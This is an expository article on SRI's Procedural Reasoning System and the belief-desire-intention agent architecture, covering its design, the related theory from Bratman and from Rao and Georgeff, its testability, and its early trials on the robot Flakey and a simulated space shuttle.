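# SRI's Procedural Reasoning System and the belief-desire-intention agent architecture

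## How the Procedural Reasoning System works

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) is a computer program for controlling robots and machinery in surroundings that change as it runs. Michael Georgeff, Amy Lansky and colleagues developed it in the 1980s at the Artificial Intelligence Center of SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. PRS keeps separate records of its current information about the world, the results it should achieve, and the courses of action it has adopted. Its developers called these beliefs, goals (or desires) and intentions. PRS became the best-known basis for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs described or built in those terms.

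In PRS, "belief", "goal" and "intention" have technical meanings that differ from their everyday ones. A belief is a database entry, which may be false. A goal is a behaviour or result that the program is to produce. An intention is a course of action that the program has adopted, whether that course is running, waiting or suspended. The developers drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human intention, but the way the program runs does not depend on whether his account is correct. Many later BDI systems use the same vocabulary but have little else in common with SRI's code.

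### The problem

The work began in May 1984 under a contract with NASA's Ames Research Center. It concerned equipment failures on spacecraft, which astronauts handled by following printed charts of tests and actions. The final report, *Development of an Expert System for Representing Procedural Knowledge* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1985), explained why existing software suited such charts badly. Expert systems, which reason from if-then rules collected from specialists, lose the order of the steps unless every rule also includes a bookkeeping condition such as "at Control Point 1.1". Ordinary programs keep the order but call each subroutine by an arbitrary name, so a call to "Procedure 1.7" runs that procedure even when another would restore the tank pressure better.

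Georgeff and Lansky's best example was a recent shuttle flight that had aborted. The onboard system had a record that a manifold (a section of the propellant plumbing) was closed, but it could not get past an instruction to close it because every available closing procedure assumed the manifold was open. They therefore wrote each step as a condition to reach, so that the program moves on if the condition already holds.

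They called this first version PES, the SRI Procedural Expert System. Pierre Bessière developed much of the theory and code with them. Georgeff and Lansky published the formalism behind it in *Procedural Knowledge* (1986), and by 1987 the program had its lasting name, the Procedural Reasoning System. François Félix Ingrand later became Georgeff's main co-author on the shuttle work.

*Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) contains the best-known statement of the problem, which is more general than the one in the NASA report. Most planning systems then in use had two parts. A plan constructor worked out an entire course of action, down to actions the machine could perform directly, before a plan executor began to carry it out. But much of the relevant information becomes available only along the way. Someone driving to the airport, for example, learns which lane to take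 by being on the road. The search for a plan can also grow exponentially, and these planners took as long as they needed, however urgent the situation was. *Reasoning and Planning in Dynamic Domains* (Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers, 1987) described the overall fault as overcommitment. SRI's earlier robot, Shakey, was effectively unable to take on new goals while it travelled from one place to another, with only low-level feedback and emergency sensors still working.

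Reactive robots had the opposite weakness. Rodney Brooks at MIT had proposed dividing a robot's control into separate units, each producing one behaviour using the sensors and motors it needed. Georgeff and Lansky accepted that such designs could be more robust than traditional ones. But they objected that the research dealt almost entirely with navigation and low-level action, and offered no way to change priorities completely, to defer or abandon a plan, or to weigh one task against another.

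The contrast was probably less stark than this suggests. The SRI group cited existing planners that mixed planning with acting, objecting mainly that they stayed tied to their initial goals. In *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*, Georgeff and Ingrand (1989) also acknowledged that James Firby's RAP system had many features in common with PRS. According to them, PRS differed in its mechanisms for balancing time spent deciding against limits on time and information.

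### Beliefs, goals and knowledge areas

Facts in the PRS database are statements in first-order logic. For example, (position v1 cl) records that valve v1 is closed. A user enters some facts at the start, typically permanent ones such as how the parts of a machine connect. PRS adds others as it runs, and it has to remove old entries that conflict with new ones. The database also holds "metalevel" facts, which describe PRS itself. For example, (goal g) is true when g is one of PRS's current goals.

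Goals in most planners of the time described a state of the world to reach. In PRS they describe behaviours, which formally are sequences of world states. Three operators turn a statement p about a single state into a condition on a whole sequence:

| Written | True of a sequence of states when | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| (! p) | p holds in the last state | achieve p |
| (? p) | p holds in the first state | test for p |
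| (# p) | p stays unchanged throughout | maintain p |

(! (position v1 cl)) is the goal of closing the valve, and (? (position v1 cl)) is the goal of checking whether it is closed. Joining two goals with "and" specifies behaviours that satisfy both, which lets an author ask for p while keeping q as it was. The 1985 definition of the test operator was stricter, because it also required p to hold in the last state so that a test could not destroy the condition it tested for. Later versions added an operator that waits until p becomes true.

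Procedures in PRS are called "knowledge areas", or KAs, for what Georgeff and Lansky describe as historical reasons. Later systems call them plans. A KA has an invocation condition and a body, which is a graph like a flowchart in which every arc carries a subgoal. The KA succeeds if PRS achieves each subgoal along some path from the start node to an end node. The body can include branches, loops and recursion. Because the arcs hold subgoals rather than fixed actions, PRS determines how to achieve each step only when it reaches that step. Some KAs have, instead of a body, an action that the machine can perform directly, and the expansion into subgoals stops there.

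The invocation condition specifies when the KA is useful. It is needed because a procedure can achieve a goal and still be a bad choice. Georgeff and Lansky gave the example in 1985 of reducing the pressure in a fuel tank by blowing it up. The condition can refer to goals, beliefs or both. A KA that responds to a new goal produces goal-directed behaviour, while one that responds to a new fact, such as an alarm, produces reactive behaviour. PRS combines the strengths of planners and reactive robots by using the same format and matching process for both kinds of KA.

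In *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, Georgeff and Ingrand described a KA from the shuttle application for opening or closing a valve. A request to move the valve triggers the KA. Its body asks the astronaut to set the right switch, waits for a limited time for an indicator to show the valve in the requested position, and then sends the requester a message reporting success or failure.

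In 1985 Georgeff and Lansky claimed that once people had validated every KA separately, no situation could arise in which the KAs would run incorrectly. Each KA is a statement of fact about the world (if these subgoals come true in this order, that result follows), so a person can check it without looking at any other KA. The claim seems right about what each procedure achieves, but separate checks do much less to establish which procedure should run first, and the faulty sensor example below depends on that order.

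### The interpreter and its intentions

The interpreter is the loop that runs the rest of the system. In the 1987 design, it kept the active KAs on a single "process stack", which Georgeff and Lansky described as the system's current intentions. When a running KA posted a subgoal, the interpreter found a KA for that subgoal and put it on top of the stack.

A stack suits nested tasks but is awkward for several tasks that are each waiting for something different, which the shuttle constantly produced. A valve takes about two seconds to move after someone flips its switch. During that time, the switch and the indicator disagree, and the indicator temporarily shows a striped reading that can also signal a fault. According to Georgeff and Ingrand, a single request to close a valve therefore produces three tasks. One carries out the request, another monitors the mismatch, and the third checks that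 the striped reading clears within ten seconds. The last two tasks suspend themselves immediately and resume only when their conditions are met.

By 1989 an "intention structure" holding many intentions had replaced the single stack. Each intention is itself a stack, made up of one initial KA and the further KAs working on its subgoals. An intention may be active, suspended until something explicitly activates it, or suspended until a stated condition holds. The structure also puts the intentions in a partial order. If one intention precedes another, PRS must finish or drop the first before it can run any of the second. Only intentions with nothing ahead of them, called "roots", can run.

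Ingrand and Georgeff (1990) describe the loop in some detail in *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems*. Slightly simplified, one cycle goes as follows.

1. The interpreter takes in new facts, goals and messages, and compares them with the invocation conditions of the KAs. It uses only pattern matching here and draws no inferences.
2. It records the list of applicable KAs in the database, as a new fact about itself.
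3. That fact may trigger metalevel KAs. If so, they replace the earlier KAs on the list, and the interpreter repeats the step until nothing further responds.
4. It selects one KA at random from the last list that was not empty. A KA that answers a new belief or an outside goal becomes a new intention at the root of the structure. A KA that serves a subgoal joins the intention that posted the subgoal.
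5. It picks a root intention and runs one step of it, which either performs an action or posts new subgoals. Then the cycle starts again.

The random choice affects the outcome only when no metalevel KA has been supplied to make the decision. Metalevel KAs have the same format as other KAs but act on PRS's own beliefs, goals and intentions. Suppose two ordinary KAs apply. The fact recording this can trigger a metalevel KA written to compare such candidates. That KA is then the only entry on the list, so PRS selects it, and when it runs it can place both candidates on the intention structure in whatever order its author specified. If several metalevel KAs respond, another can choose among them.

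Other defaults also limit the number of decisions PRS makes. Once it has started pursuing a goal through a set of subgoals, it does not look for a different route, even if changed circumstances have made one better. Georgeff and Ingrand accepted this limitation because constant reassessment takes too long in a fast-changing setting and the original choice is usually right. If a KA fails, the interpreter tries each of the other applicable KAs once and gives up the goal if they all fail. Georgeff and Ingrand contrasted this with Firby's RAP, which kept retrying the same procedures and so risked looping indefinitely. A metalevel KA can override any of these defaults, for instance by ordering another attempt.

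### How soon PRS registers an event

A controller that notices a leak too late is of little use, so the SRI group put weight on a proof that PRS detects every relevant event within a fixed time. The argument is short. Let p be the longest time that any single action can take, n the largest number of events that can arrive per second, and t the longest time the interpreter needs to find the KAs that apply to one event. At worst an event arrives just as the longest action begins, and has to wait p seconds for it to end. Other events keep arriving during the delay. If the whole delay is R, there can be up to nR of them, and each costs t seconds of matching. Hence

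R = p + nRt, which gives R = p / (1 − nt).

The formula holds only while nt is less than 1, that is, while the interpreter can process events faster than they arrive. If p were half a second and t a twentieth of a second, the delay would be at most one second at ten events per second and at most five seconds at eighteen, but it would have no bound at twenty. The guarantee thus depends on knowing the highest event rate in advance, and the maximum delay grows quickly as nt approaches 1.

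Two design choices keep p and t small. The user decides how finely to divide the actions, and Ingrand and Georgeff found a maximum of one second per action satisfactory in the shuttle application. Matching stays fast because it involves no deduction. When a problem needs lengthy reasoning, a metalevel KA carries it out in steps, and the interpreter can interrupt it after each one, as it can any other task. PRS therefore keeps registering events while it decides what to do about earlier ones.

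After registering an event, PRS may still have to choose between several remedies or decide whether to suspend its current task. The metalevel KAs that make these choices can take arbitrarily long. Ingrand and Georgeff wrote that the full response time cannot be bounded in general, but they described two ways to bound it for a particular application. The developer can ensure that every decision procedure finishes within a known time, or write a special scheduling KA, itself time-limited, that interrupts any ongoing deliberation and starts the best available remedy.

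This qualifies a claim from the year before, when Georgeff and Ingrand listed "guaranteed response" among the published criteria for real-time systems that PRS had met. In their paper on spacecraft systems, they state more carefully that a user can prove that an application works in real time, provided that the timing of its metalevel KAs can be analyzed. The interpreter by itself guarantees only detection, and any further guarantee depends on the KAs that people write for it.

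### A stuck pressure sensor

Georgeff and Ingrand worked through a case in which the order of two tasks determines whether PRS gives a correct report. The case comes from the shuttle's Reaction Control System, the small jets that turn the craft. Helium keeps the propellant tanks at about 245 pounds per square inch, and a tank may have two sensors measuring the same pressure. The application ran two copies of PRS side by side, which exchanged messages and each had their own database, goals and KAs. One, named RCS, held the malfunction procedures from the astronauts' manuals. The other, INTERFACE, handled sensors, switches and valves.

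Suppose one of the two sensors on an oxidizer tank sticks at 170 psi. The low reading sets off an alarm. RCS responds with its procedure for pressure alarms, which first checks whether the alarm is genuine by requesting the tank's pressure from INTERFACE. Meanwhile, INTERFACE has detected that the two sensors disagree, with one reading 170 psi and the other 245. This triggers a KA that waits a few seconds in case the mismatch is temporary, then treats the sensor whose reading is outside the normal limits as faulty. Astronauts and mission controllers use the same test.

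INTERFACE now has two procedures to run, each reasonable on its own. One answers pressure requests by averaging the available readings, which is sensible as long as both sensors work. If it runs first, INTERFACE reports 207 psi, which matches neither sensor's reading nor the tank's actual pressure.

To fix this, the application's developers labeled every KA that should run as soon as possible a "safety handler", including the check for faulty sensors. They also wrote a metalevel KA that responds whenever more than one KA is applicable and places all safety handlers ahead of other intentions in the partial order. The reply to RCS then stays blocked during the few seconds the sensor check takes, even though INTERFACE has nothing more urgent to do with that request. When the check finishes, INTERFACE disregards the stuck sensor and reports 245 psi, and RCS concludes that the alarm was false.

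Adding the sensor failure to the database also triggers another KA, without any procedure having to call it by name. This KA encodes the flight rule that protection against overpressure is lost while that sensor is out of action, because the same sensor warns the shuttle's computers of excess pressure.

The example shows why metalevel KAs are useful, since they let programmers change the order of work without rewriting either procedure. But PRS would not have worked out on its own that a suspect reading needs checking before anyone relies on it. A person saw the danger and supplied the label and the rule.

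### What people have to supply

Georgeff and Lansky thought the ability to form plans from first principles was desirable, but PRS gets most of its competence from procedures that people have already written. NASA's manuals helped the shuttle project, but less than the team had hoped. They listed tests and actions without stating their purpose, which a KA needs because its arcs are labeled with goals. Georgeff and Lansky expected to learn the missing purposes by interviewing mission controllers and engineers. They also typed in the layout of the jets, tanks and valves by hand, as a long list of logical facts.

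PRS has little protection against a badly written procedure. In the 1985 version, the interpreter assumed that a KA that ran to its end had achieved the goal named in its invocation condition, even if an error in the KA meant that it had not. Georgeff and Ingrand fairly presented the user's freedom to specify any scheduling scheme as an advantage, but somebody still has to find a good one. As of 1990 there was little evidence to guide that choice. Ingrand and Georgeff reported that one set of default rules and metalevel procedures had worked on the shuttle problem, but they had not yet tested whether it would suit other domains.

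Georgeff and Ingrand argued that a system like this does plan, because choosing a course of action on any information at all amounts to forming a plan. They conceded that the shuttle application planned only weakly, and found it interesting how little planning was needed given a rich enough stock of procedures. However, by the 1985 estimate, no written malfunction procedure fits in about 10 to 20 percent of cases, and controllers, engineers and astronauts then have to devise a test from their understanding of the equipment. Georgeff and Lansky judged much of this reasoning to be beyond any automatic system of the time, including the first version of PRS.

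## Theory: why an agent should have intentions

PRS stores intentions in their own data structure. A program could instead work out at every moment which action best serves its goals given its beliefs. The first argument for storing intentions separately came from the philosophy of action, and a later one concerned limited computing time.

### Bratman's claim and IRMA

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires. A person who desires two incompatible things still has to choose between them. Once they intend one, they have made that choice and can work out how to do it. Intentions therefore narrow what a limited reasoner has to think about. In her part of *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues (1999), Martha Pollack recalled that Bratman began by wondering why people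 form intentions at all, and that this narrowing was his answer.

Philosophers still dispute whether intentions can be reduced to beliefs and desires. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, cites David Velleman and Michael Ridge for the view that intentions are complexes of beliefs and desires, but considers the question of little or no importance for AI. That seems right, because a programmer can store intentions separately whatever they consist of in people. Only the claim about narrowing bears on whether doing so helps.

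*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned that claim into the outline of a program, which became known as IRMA (the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture). David Israel and Pollack worked at SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center, and all three belonged to the Rational Agency Project at Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information, as did Georgeff, Lansky, Phil Cohen and Kurt Konolige. IRMA and PRS probably influenced each other, since the IRMA paper cites PRS as an existing system that acts on plans with details still missing.

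Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. The first of its several jobs is to fix a terminal with a faulty display. Rosie decides to replace the picture tube and sets off with a new one. This intention gives Rosie a specific problem to reason about, which is how to replace the tube. It also rules out options incompatible with the replacement and lets Rosie plan its later jobs on the assumption that this one will get done.

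In IRMA, new options come from two components. A means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill in existing plans, and an opportunity analyzer proposes responses to changes in the surroundings. A "compatibility filter" then removes the options that conflict with existing plans, and the agent weighs the rest against each other in deliberation. The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, or it saves nothing. It might check only whether a new action overlaps in time and place with one that the agent already intends. Bratman and colleagues accepted some errors in return for speed, including "leaky" filters that let conflicting options through and "clogged" ones that block harmless options.

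With the filter alone, Rosie would replace the tube even after discovering that someone had merely turned the contrast down. IRMA therefore has a "filter override", a set of conditions under which the agent considers an option even though it conflicts with existing plans. Turning up the contrast is so much cheaper than a new tube that Rosie is right to reconsider. But suppose instead that the old tube turns out to be repairable, and a complicated comparison shows that repair is slightly better. If that improvement is worth less than the time Rosie spent on the comparison, Rosie should have ignored the option, even though deliberation improved the plan.

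An agent is "cautious" when a conflicting option triggers the override and "bold" when it does not. Bratman and colleagues pointed out that a designer who tunes the override to reduce wasteful caution makes harmful boldness more likely, and vice versa. They considered a perfect override impossible, and one would make deliberation pointless because the agent could adopt every conflicting option that triggered it.

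They left the override's conditions open, and according to Cariani most later work either did the same or replaced the problem with a slightly different one. Cariani proposes that an agent reconsider when a conflicting option is sufficiently valuable on some dimension that takes almost no effort to check. For Rosie, that could be the price of parts. *Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) describes a simulated robot that used another easily checked signal when it had to visit two rooms. Its navigation software continually rated the current route from 0 to 1. When a closed door left only a cluttered corridor, the rating fell to 0.2, and the robot reconsidered and visited the other room first. When the same thing happened later with no alternative left, it reconsidered and kept its intention.

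### Rao and Georgeff's argument

Anand Rao and Georgeff, by then at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne, based their argument for intentions on the demands of an agent's tasks rather than on human psychology. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) considers tasks such as managing air traffic, but the steps of the argument also apply to Rosie.

1. The world changes, and no single observation reveals all of it. The agent therefore has to store what it has learned. These are its beliefs.
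2. It has several objectives, which it may be unable to achieve together, and it needs information about them and their priorities. These are its desires.
3. It has to select an action, and the world changes at a rate comparable to the agent's own reasoning and acting. Something important may therefore happen while it is selecting, or while it is carrying out its choice.
4. A faster, rougher method of selection reduces the risk of a change during selection. For changes during execution there are two simple policies, and both fail. An agent that selects afresh at every change loses time for acting, and further changes may overtake its calculations. An agent that never reconsiders may finish a plan that no longer works.
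5. The agent should therefore reconsider only sometimes, which means that it has to store its current choice in the meantime. This is its intention.

The last step depends on Rao and Georgeff's explicit assumption that the agent can instantly recognize potentially significant changes. This leaves out much of the difficulty of designing IRMA's override. Rosie has to know, before thinking about either, that the contrast knob deserves attention and the spare tube on the shelf does not.

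The premise about decision theory is also too strong. Rao and Georgeff wrote that decision theory "demands" a new selection whenever the environment changes, and Georgeff repeated in 1999 that an agent following classical decision theory should always replan. This is true of a theory that assumes calculation takes no time, but an agent for which that assumption held would lose nothing by recalculating. Other decision theorists had already taken the time into account. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1989), treated a computation as an action, worth performing only if the expected improvement in the agent's choice exceeds the loss from the delay. Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), went further and asked which program performs best on a given machine in a given environment. Under either approach, Rosie should often carry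 on without comparing tubes.

Rao and Georgeff knew of the earlier work and cited it in 1991 as one way to model deliberation. A weaker form of their conclusion still holds. An agent that follows a plan for more than one step needs to store it, whichever theory determines when it reconsiders. But the stored plan doesn't have to filter out other options the way Bratman's intentions do. Whether filtering is worthwhile depends on how demanding deliberation is, and Cariani quotes Pollack and Marc Ringuette conceding that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is extremely simple.

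Bratman later conjectured that designers of artificial planners may need a different theory of stable intentions from the one that suits reflective people. So even if intentions succeeded completely in software, that would not settle what makes it rational for people to keep theirs.

### A logic of branching futures

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) gave one of the first formal accounts of intention, defining it in terms of beliefs and goals. Its central notion is the persistent goal. Rosie has a persistent goal that the display work if it wants the display to work, believes that it doesn't yet, and will keep the goal until it believes either that the display works or that it never will. To intend an action is, roughly, to have a persistent goal of having done it knowingly.

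The web survey page *Cohen and Levesque* (1994) lists seven properties of intention that Cohen and Levesque took from Bratman as requirements. For example, an agent believes its intentions are possible, and it need not intend all their expected side effects. Their definition thus kept Bratman's description of what intentions do but dropped his claim that intentions do not reduce to other attitudes.

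Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, instead made intention a basic notion alongside belief and goal. They represented each possible world as a "time tree", with one past and a branching future. The branches within a tree are the courses of action open to the agent, and differences between trees reflect what the agent does not know.

If Rosie does not know whether the old tube can be repaired, it has two "belief-accessible" worlds, meaning worlds that are possible as far as it knows. Its desire-accessible worlds (called goal-accessible in 1991) contain only the branches it wants, and its intention-accessible worlds contain only the branches it has committed to.

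| Worlds | If the old tube is beyond repair | If the old tube is repairable |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-accessible | replace; try to repair and fail; leave it | replace; repair; leave it |
| Desire-accessible | replace | replace; repair |
| Intention-accessible | replace | replace |

Rosie believes whatever is true in all of its belief-accessible worlds, and the same rule applies to desires and intentions. It therefore intends to replace the tube but does not believe the tube is repairable.

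In 1995 Rao and Georgeff connected this picture with decision theory. An ordinary decision tree has choice points for the agent and chance points for the environment. Their procedure removes the chance points by making a separate tree for each outcome. The probabilities of the trees represent the agent's beliefs, the payoffs of the branches represent its desires, and the best branches represent its intentions. For cases without reliable numbers, they simplified further, so that an agent either believes a statement or does not.

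The logical rules for belief are called KD45. K means that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, and D that its beliefs are consistent. 4 means that if the agent believes something, it believes that it does, and 5 that if it doesn't believe something, it believes that it doesn't. KD45 does not require beliefs to be true. Desires and intentions obey only K and D. Rao and Georgeff acknowledged that their agent unrealistically believes, desires and intends every logical truth, a kind of problem common in such logics.

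Further rules connect desires to beliefs. Under "strong realism", an agent can desire a result only if it believes that some available course of action leads to it. Under "weak realism", it can desire any result that it does not believe is out of reach. If Rosie had forgotten the new tube, repair would be its only option, and repair works in just one of the two belief-accessible worlds. Weak realism would still let Rosie have a working display as a goal, but strong realism would not. Under Cohen and Levesque's "realism", an agent desires everything it believes, so if Rosie believes that the building will close tonight, the closure becomes one of its goals.

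Rao and Georgeff avoided this result and a related one about side effects. In their example, a patient intends to have a tooth filled and is certain that it will hurt, but does not intend the pain. Similarly, Rosie can intend to replace the tube without intending to use up its only spare. Their logic permits this by allowing intention-accessible worlds that the agent believes to be impossible, such as one in which the replacement leaves the spare unused. This gives the right answer, though in a rather artificial way. According to Rao and Georgeff, Cohen and Levesque's theory gives that answer only if the agent at some point stops believing that the side effect will follow.

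By 1995 Rao and Georgeff had distinguished twelve possible systems of this kind, and they declined to call any of them correct for all agents. They took the same view of commitment, for which they defined three strategies. The table applies these strategies to Rosie's intention to get the display working.

| Commitment | Rosie keeps the intention until it... |
|---|---|
| Blind | believes that the display works |
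| Single-minded | believes that the display works, or no longer believes that this is possible |
| Open-minded | believes that the display works, or no longer has this as a goal |

Under strong realism, Rosie cannot keep a goal that it no longer believes possible, so an open-minded Rosie gives up in that case too. For single-minded commitment, the 1991 rule reads roughly as follows, with p for "the display works":

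INTEND(inevitably eventually p) → inevitably [INTEND(inevitably eventually p) until (BEL(p) or not BEL(possibly eventually p))]

Here "inevitably" means on every branch and "possibly" means on at least one.

The first theorems about these strategies are weaker than they look. Another rule requires the agent to give up every intention eventually, so that it cannot delay forever. A blindly committed Rosie gives up this intention only when it believes that the display works, so the rules imply that it will one day believe this, even if it never touches the terminal. Rao and Georgeff conceded that the result does not depend on whether the agent acts intentionally. They proved a more useful theorem for a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and keeps the relevant beliefs. To show that such an agent actually succeeds, they also had to assume that its beliefs are true.

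### From the logic back to PRS

The 1995 paper then describes an abstract interpreter, which repeats seven steps:

1. Generate options from the queue of events.
2. Deliberate, selecting some of the options.
3. Add the selected options to the intentions.
4. Perform an action if the agent intends one now.
5. Add new outside events to the queue.
6. Drop desires and intentions that have succeeded.
7. Drop those that have become impossible.

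Rao and Georgeff said that this loop captures the theory faithfully but that nobody could use it as it stands. The agent's beliefs, desires and intentions include everything that follows from them, and the proofs needed to work that out "are not computable". The loop also has no method for generating options and deliberating quickly enough. A theorem prover could help people reason about an agent beforehand, but might take unlimited time if it ran the agent directly.

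Rao and Georgeff made three simplifications to get a practical system. They limited beliefs to simple facts about the current state of the world, with no "or" or "if". They stored knowledge of how to achieve things in a library of ready-made plans, equivalent to PRS's knowledge areas. They represented intentions as stacks of these plans. The result was a simplified version of PRS and its successor dMARS.

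These changes remove much of what the logic described. Rosie's database can leave out the cause of the fault, but it cannot record that the cause is either the tube or the contrast, so a single incomplete description replaces the set of possible worlds. The plan library replaces the tree of possible futures, and programmers make some of the agent's choices when they write it. In the air-traffic system OASIS, for example, the aircraft agents' plans included only the most fuel-efficient trajectories.

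Rao and Georgeff offered no proof that the simplified program obeys the axioms. The logic seems best understood as a specification and a vocabulary for describing agents, and PRS as a program that can be described in the same terms. Beginning with Rao's AgentSpeak(L) in 1996, researchers narrowed the gap between the logic and working programs by starting from the programs and defining small agent languages with exact rules of execution.

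PRS's link to Bratman is looser still. In 1999 Pollack distinguished three things that people had confused: BDI models, IRMA models and PRS. BDI models explain practical reasoning in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. IRMA models add what she called Bratman's Claim, that agents tend to bypass full consideration of options that conflict with their intentions. PRS is a programming environment whose users decide how the three attitudes affect each other, so a PRS application may or may not follow Bratman's Claim. The basic PRS interpreter supports her point, since it adopts new procedures without checking whether they conflict with existing intentions. If Rosie ran on PRS, somebody would have to write the compatibility filter as a metalevel KA.

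### Verification and testing

Rao and Georgeff expected explicit beliefs, desires and intentions to make systems easier to build, maintain and verify. They hoped that developers who knew how the environment changes could use the logic to design agents that show "all and only the desired behaviours". In 1993 they had described a way to check some properties of an agent automatically from its logical constraints and commitment strategy. But a proof about the idealized agent applies to a PRS program only if the program satisfies the same constraints, which they had not proved.

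The usual alternative is testing. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, estimated its difficulty by counting the different paths that a run can take. Leaving failures aside, the number of ways to achieve a goal is the sum over its alternative plans, and the number of ways to complete a plan is the product over its subgoals. If every goal has j plans, every plan above the lowest level has k subgoals (with k greater than 1), and there are d levels of goals, the number of successful paths is

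j^((k^d − 1)/(k − 1)).

With two plans per goal, two subgoals per plan and three levels, an agent has 2⁷, or 128, possible behaviours. A third plan for every goal raises this to 3⁷, or 2,187. Rao and Georgeff considered it a strength that programmers can add plans without modifying existing ones. This may well make programs easier to write, but each added plan multiplies the number of behaviours that someone has to check.

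Recovery after failure has the larger effect, which surprised Winikoff and Cranefield. Like PRS, many BDI systems respond to a failed plan by trying another. Suppose Rosie has two one-step plans, replace and repair. Without recovery there are four possible runs, since Rosie can pick either plan and it can succeed or fail. With recovery there are six, because either plan can succeed immediately or after the other fails, and both can fail in either order. In a large program these combinations multiply. For the 128-path example, recovery raises the number of successful paths to about 6 × 10¹².

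Winikoff and Cranefield admitted that such perfectly regular programs are unrealistic, so they also analyzed a workflow with 57 goals from the carmaker Daimler. It had 294,912 successful paths without recovery and between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ with recovery, depending on the number of actions per plan. They also ran two small examples on JACK, a commercial descendant of PRS, and obtained exactly the runs their model predicted. Conventional programs of similar size had far fewer paths.

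The figures probably overstate the practical problem. Testers rarely attempt every path, and a weaker standard, such as executing every branch at least once, needs far fewer tests. Winikoff and Cranefield defended the stricter standard, arguing that a plan may behave differently after another plan has failed halfway and left its effects behind. For example, replacing the tube is a different job if Rosie has already taken the terminal apart for a repair. In 2014 they also judged that formal proof could not yet replace testing, because formal methods for agents were not ready for real-world use.

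Later work on testing was more selective. Developers commonly write test cases for expected behaviour before they write the code, and *A Behaviour-Driven Approach for Testing Requirements via User and System Stories* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff, 2023) adapted this practice to agents. This directs effort to the behaviour that users care about, but leaves most possible paths untested.

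## Tests on a robot, a simulated shuttle and a grid world

The SRI group first tested PRS on two demanding jobs, controlling a mobile robot and handling faults on a simulated space shuttle. These trials demonstrated what PRS could do, but neither compared it with another system or with a version of PRS that lacked some of its features. Later controlled experiments used much simpler agents moving around a grid to measure how long an agent should stick to a plan before reconsidering it.

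### The trial on Flakey

The robot in the 1987 trial was Flakey, then SRI's newest. SRI's abstract of *Reasoning and Planning in Dynamic Domains* names Flakey, but some later accounts mistakenly name Shakey, an earlier SRI robot.

Georgeff and Lansky imagined Flakey as an astronaut's assistant on a space station. When asked for a wrench, the robot would work out where it was kept, plan a route there, and either bring it back or explain why it could not. In a second scenario, the robot notices a warning light for one of the station's jets while fetching the wrench, deals with the jet, and then resumes the errand.

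The map in Flakey's database recorded only which rooms lay on which corridors and how the corridors joined, so a typical route was to go to the end of the corridor, turn right and enter the third room on the left. One group of KAs turned each leg of the route into subgoals, such as turning a corner. Another read the sonars, counted doorways and kept the robot aligned with the walls. Other KAs responded to obstacles and emergency lights. Several KAs could be active at once, so the robot could swerve around an obstacle while still following the hallway.

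Marcel Schoppers carried out the experiment. Flakey planned a route, manoeuvred out of its starting room and navigated hallways, intersections and corners to reach its destination. It avoided obstacles and stopped when something blocked its path completely. A person signalled the jet fault by typing at a keyboard. Flakey then broke off whatever it was doing, even planning a route, and began a diagnosis that followed NASA's real shuttle procedures.

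Georgeff and Lansky wrote that the robot had accomplished "much of" the two scenarios, but they did not list finding or carrying a wrench among its achievements. Because the fault was typed in, the trial tested whether PRS could switch tasks but not whether the robot could spot a warning light.

Their paper gives no number of runs, no success rate and no comparison with another controller. It credits the success to four features of PRS: partial planning, quick reaction to events, stored procedures and metalevel reasoning. That may be right, but all four were present throughout, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Running the same errands without the metalevel KAs, or with every movement planned in advance, would have begun to separate their effects. Two years later Georgeff and Ingrand credited the same four features with PRS's success on the shuttle problem, again without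 testing them separately.

### The simulated thrusters

The shuttle had three sets of thrusters, one forward and two aft. In each set, regulators reduced the pressure of the stored helium from about 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi) to the 245 psi used in the propellant tanks. Two redundant lines, A and B, carried the helium to each tank.

For the tests, Georgeff and Ingrand connected their two copies of PRS to a purpose-built simulator. The simulator sent sensor readings and valve feedback to INTERFACE, the copy that handled the equipment, and alarms to RCS, the copy with the malfunction procedures. When INTERFACE requested a switch change, the simulated valves responded. The team could also simulate false readings, stuck valves, leaks and regulator failures. By 1989 the application contained more than a hundred KAs and at least a thousand facts about the thrusters.

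The earlier faulty-sensor example was one test case. In another, the regulator on line A of a fuel tank fails, and the pressure rises past 300 psi and sets off an alarm. After INTERFACE checks the sensors and confirms the high reading, RCS starts a KA for overpressurized tanks, which has subgoals for closing the valves on both lines. The valve on line B is already closed, so that subgoal requires no action. RCS concludes that regulator A has failed and has line B opened instead.

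The last step is to return control of the valve on line B to the shuttle's computers, but they would shut it again if the pressure were still above 300 psi. RCS therefore sends INTERFACE a request to report when the pressure falls below that level. Until the message arrives, RCS suspends the task and works on any others it has.

When there is a leak, falling pressure sets off the alarm, and RCS first has to distinguish the leak from a failed regulator. It then asks the astronauts to close every valve in the leaking system. This isolates the sections, and RCS checks each in turn for pressure that is still dropping.

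According to Georgeff and Ingrand, PRS detected and recovered from most of the possible thruster malfunctions in simulation. They called the work "a severe and positive test", but neither of their papers gives the number of faults tried or the number PRS mishandled. The worked cases are good evidence that PRS could coordinate overlapping tasks, but much weaker evidence of how reliably it would do so.

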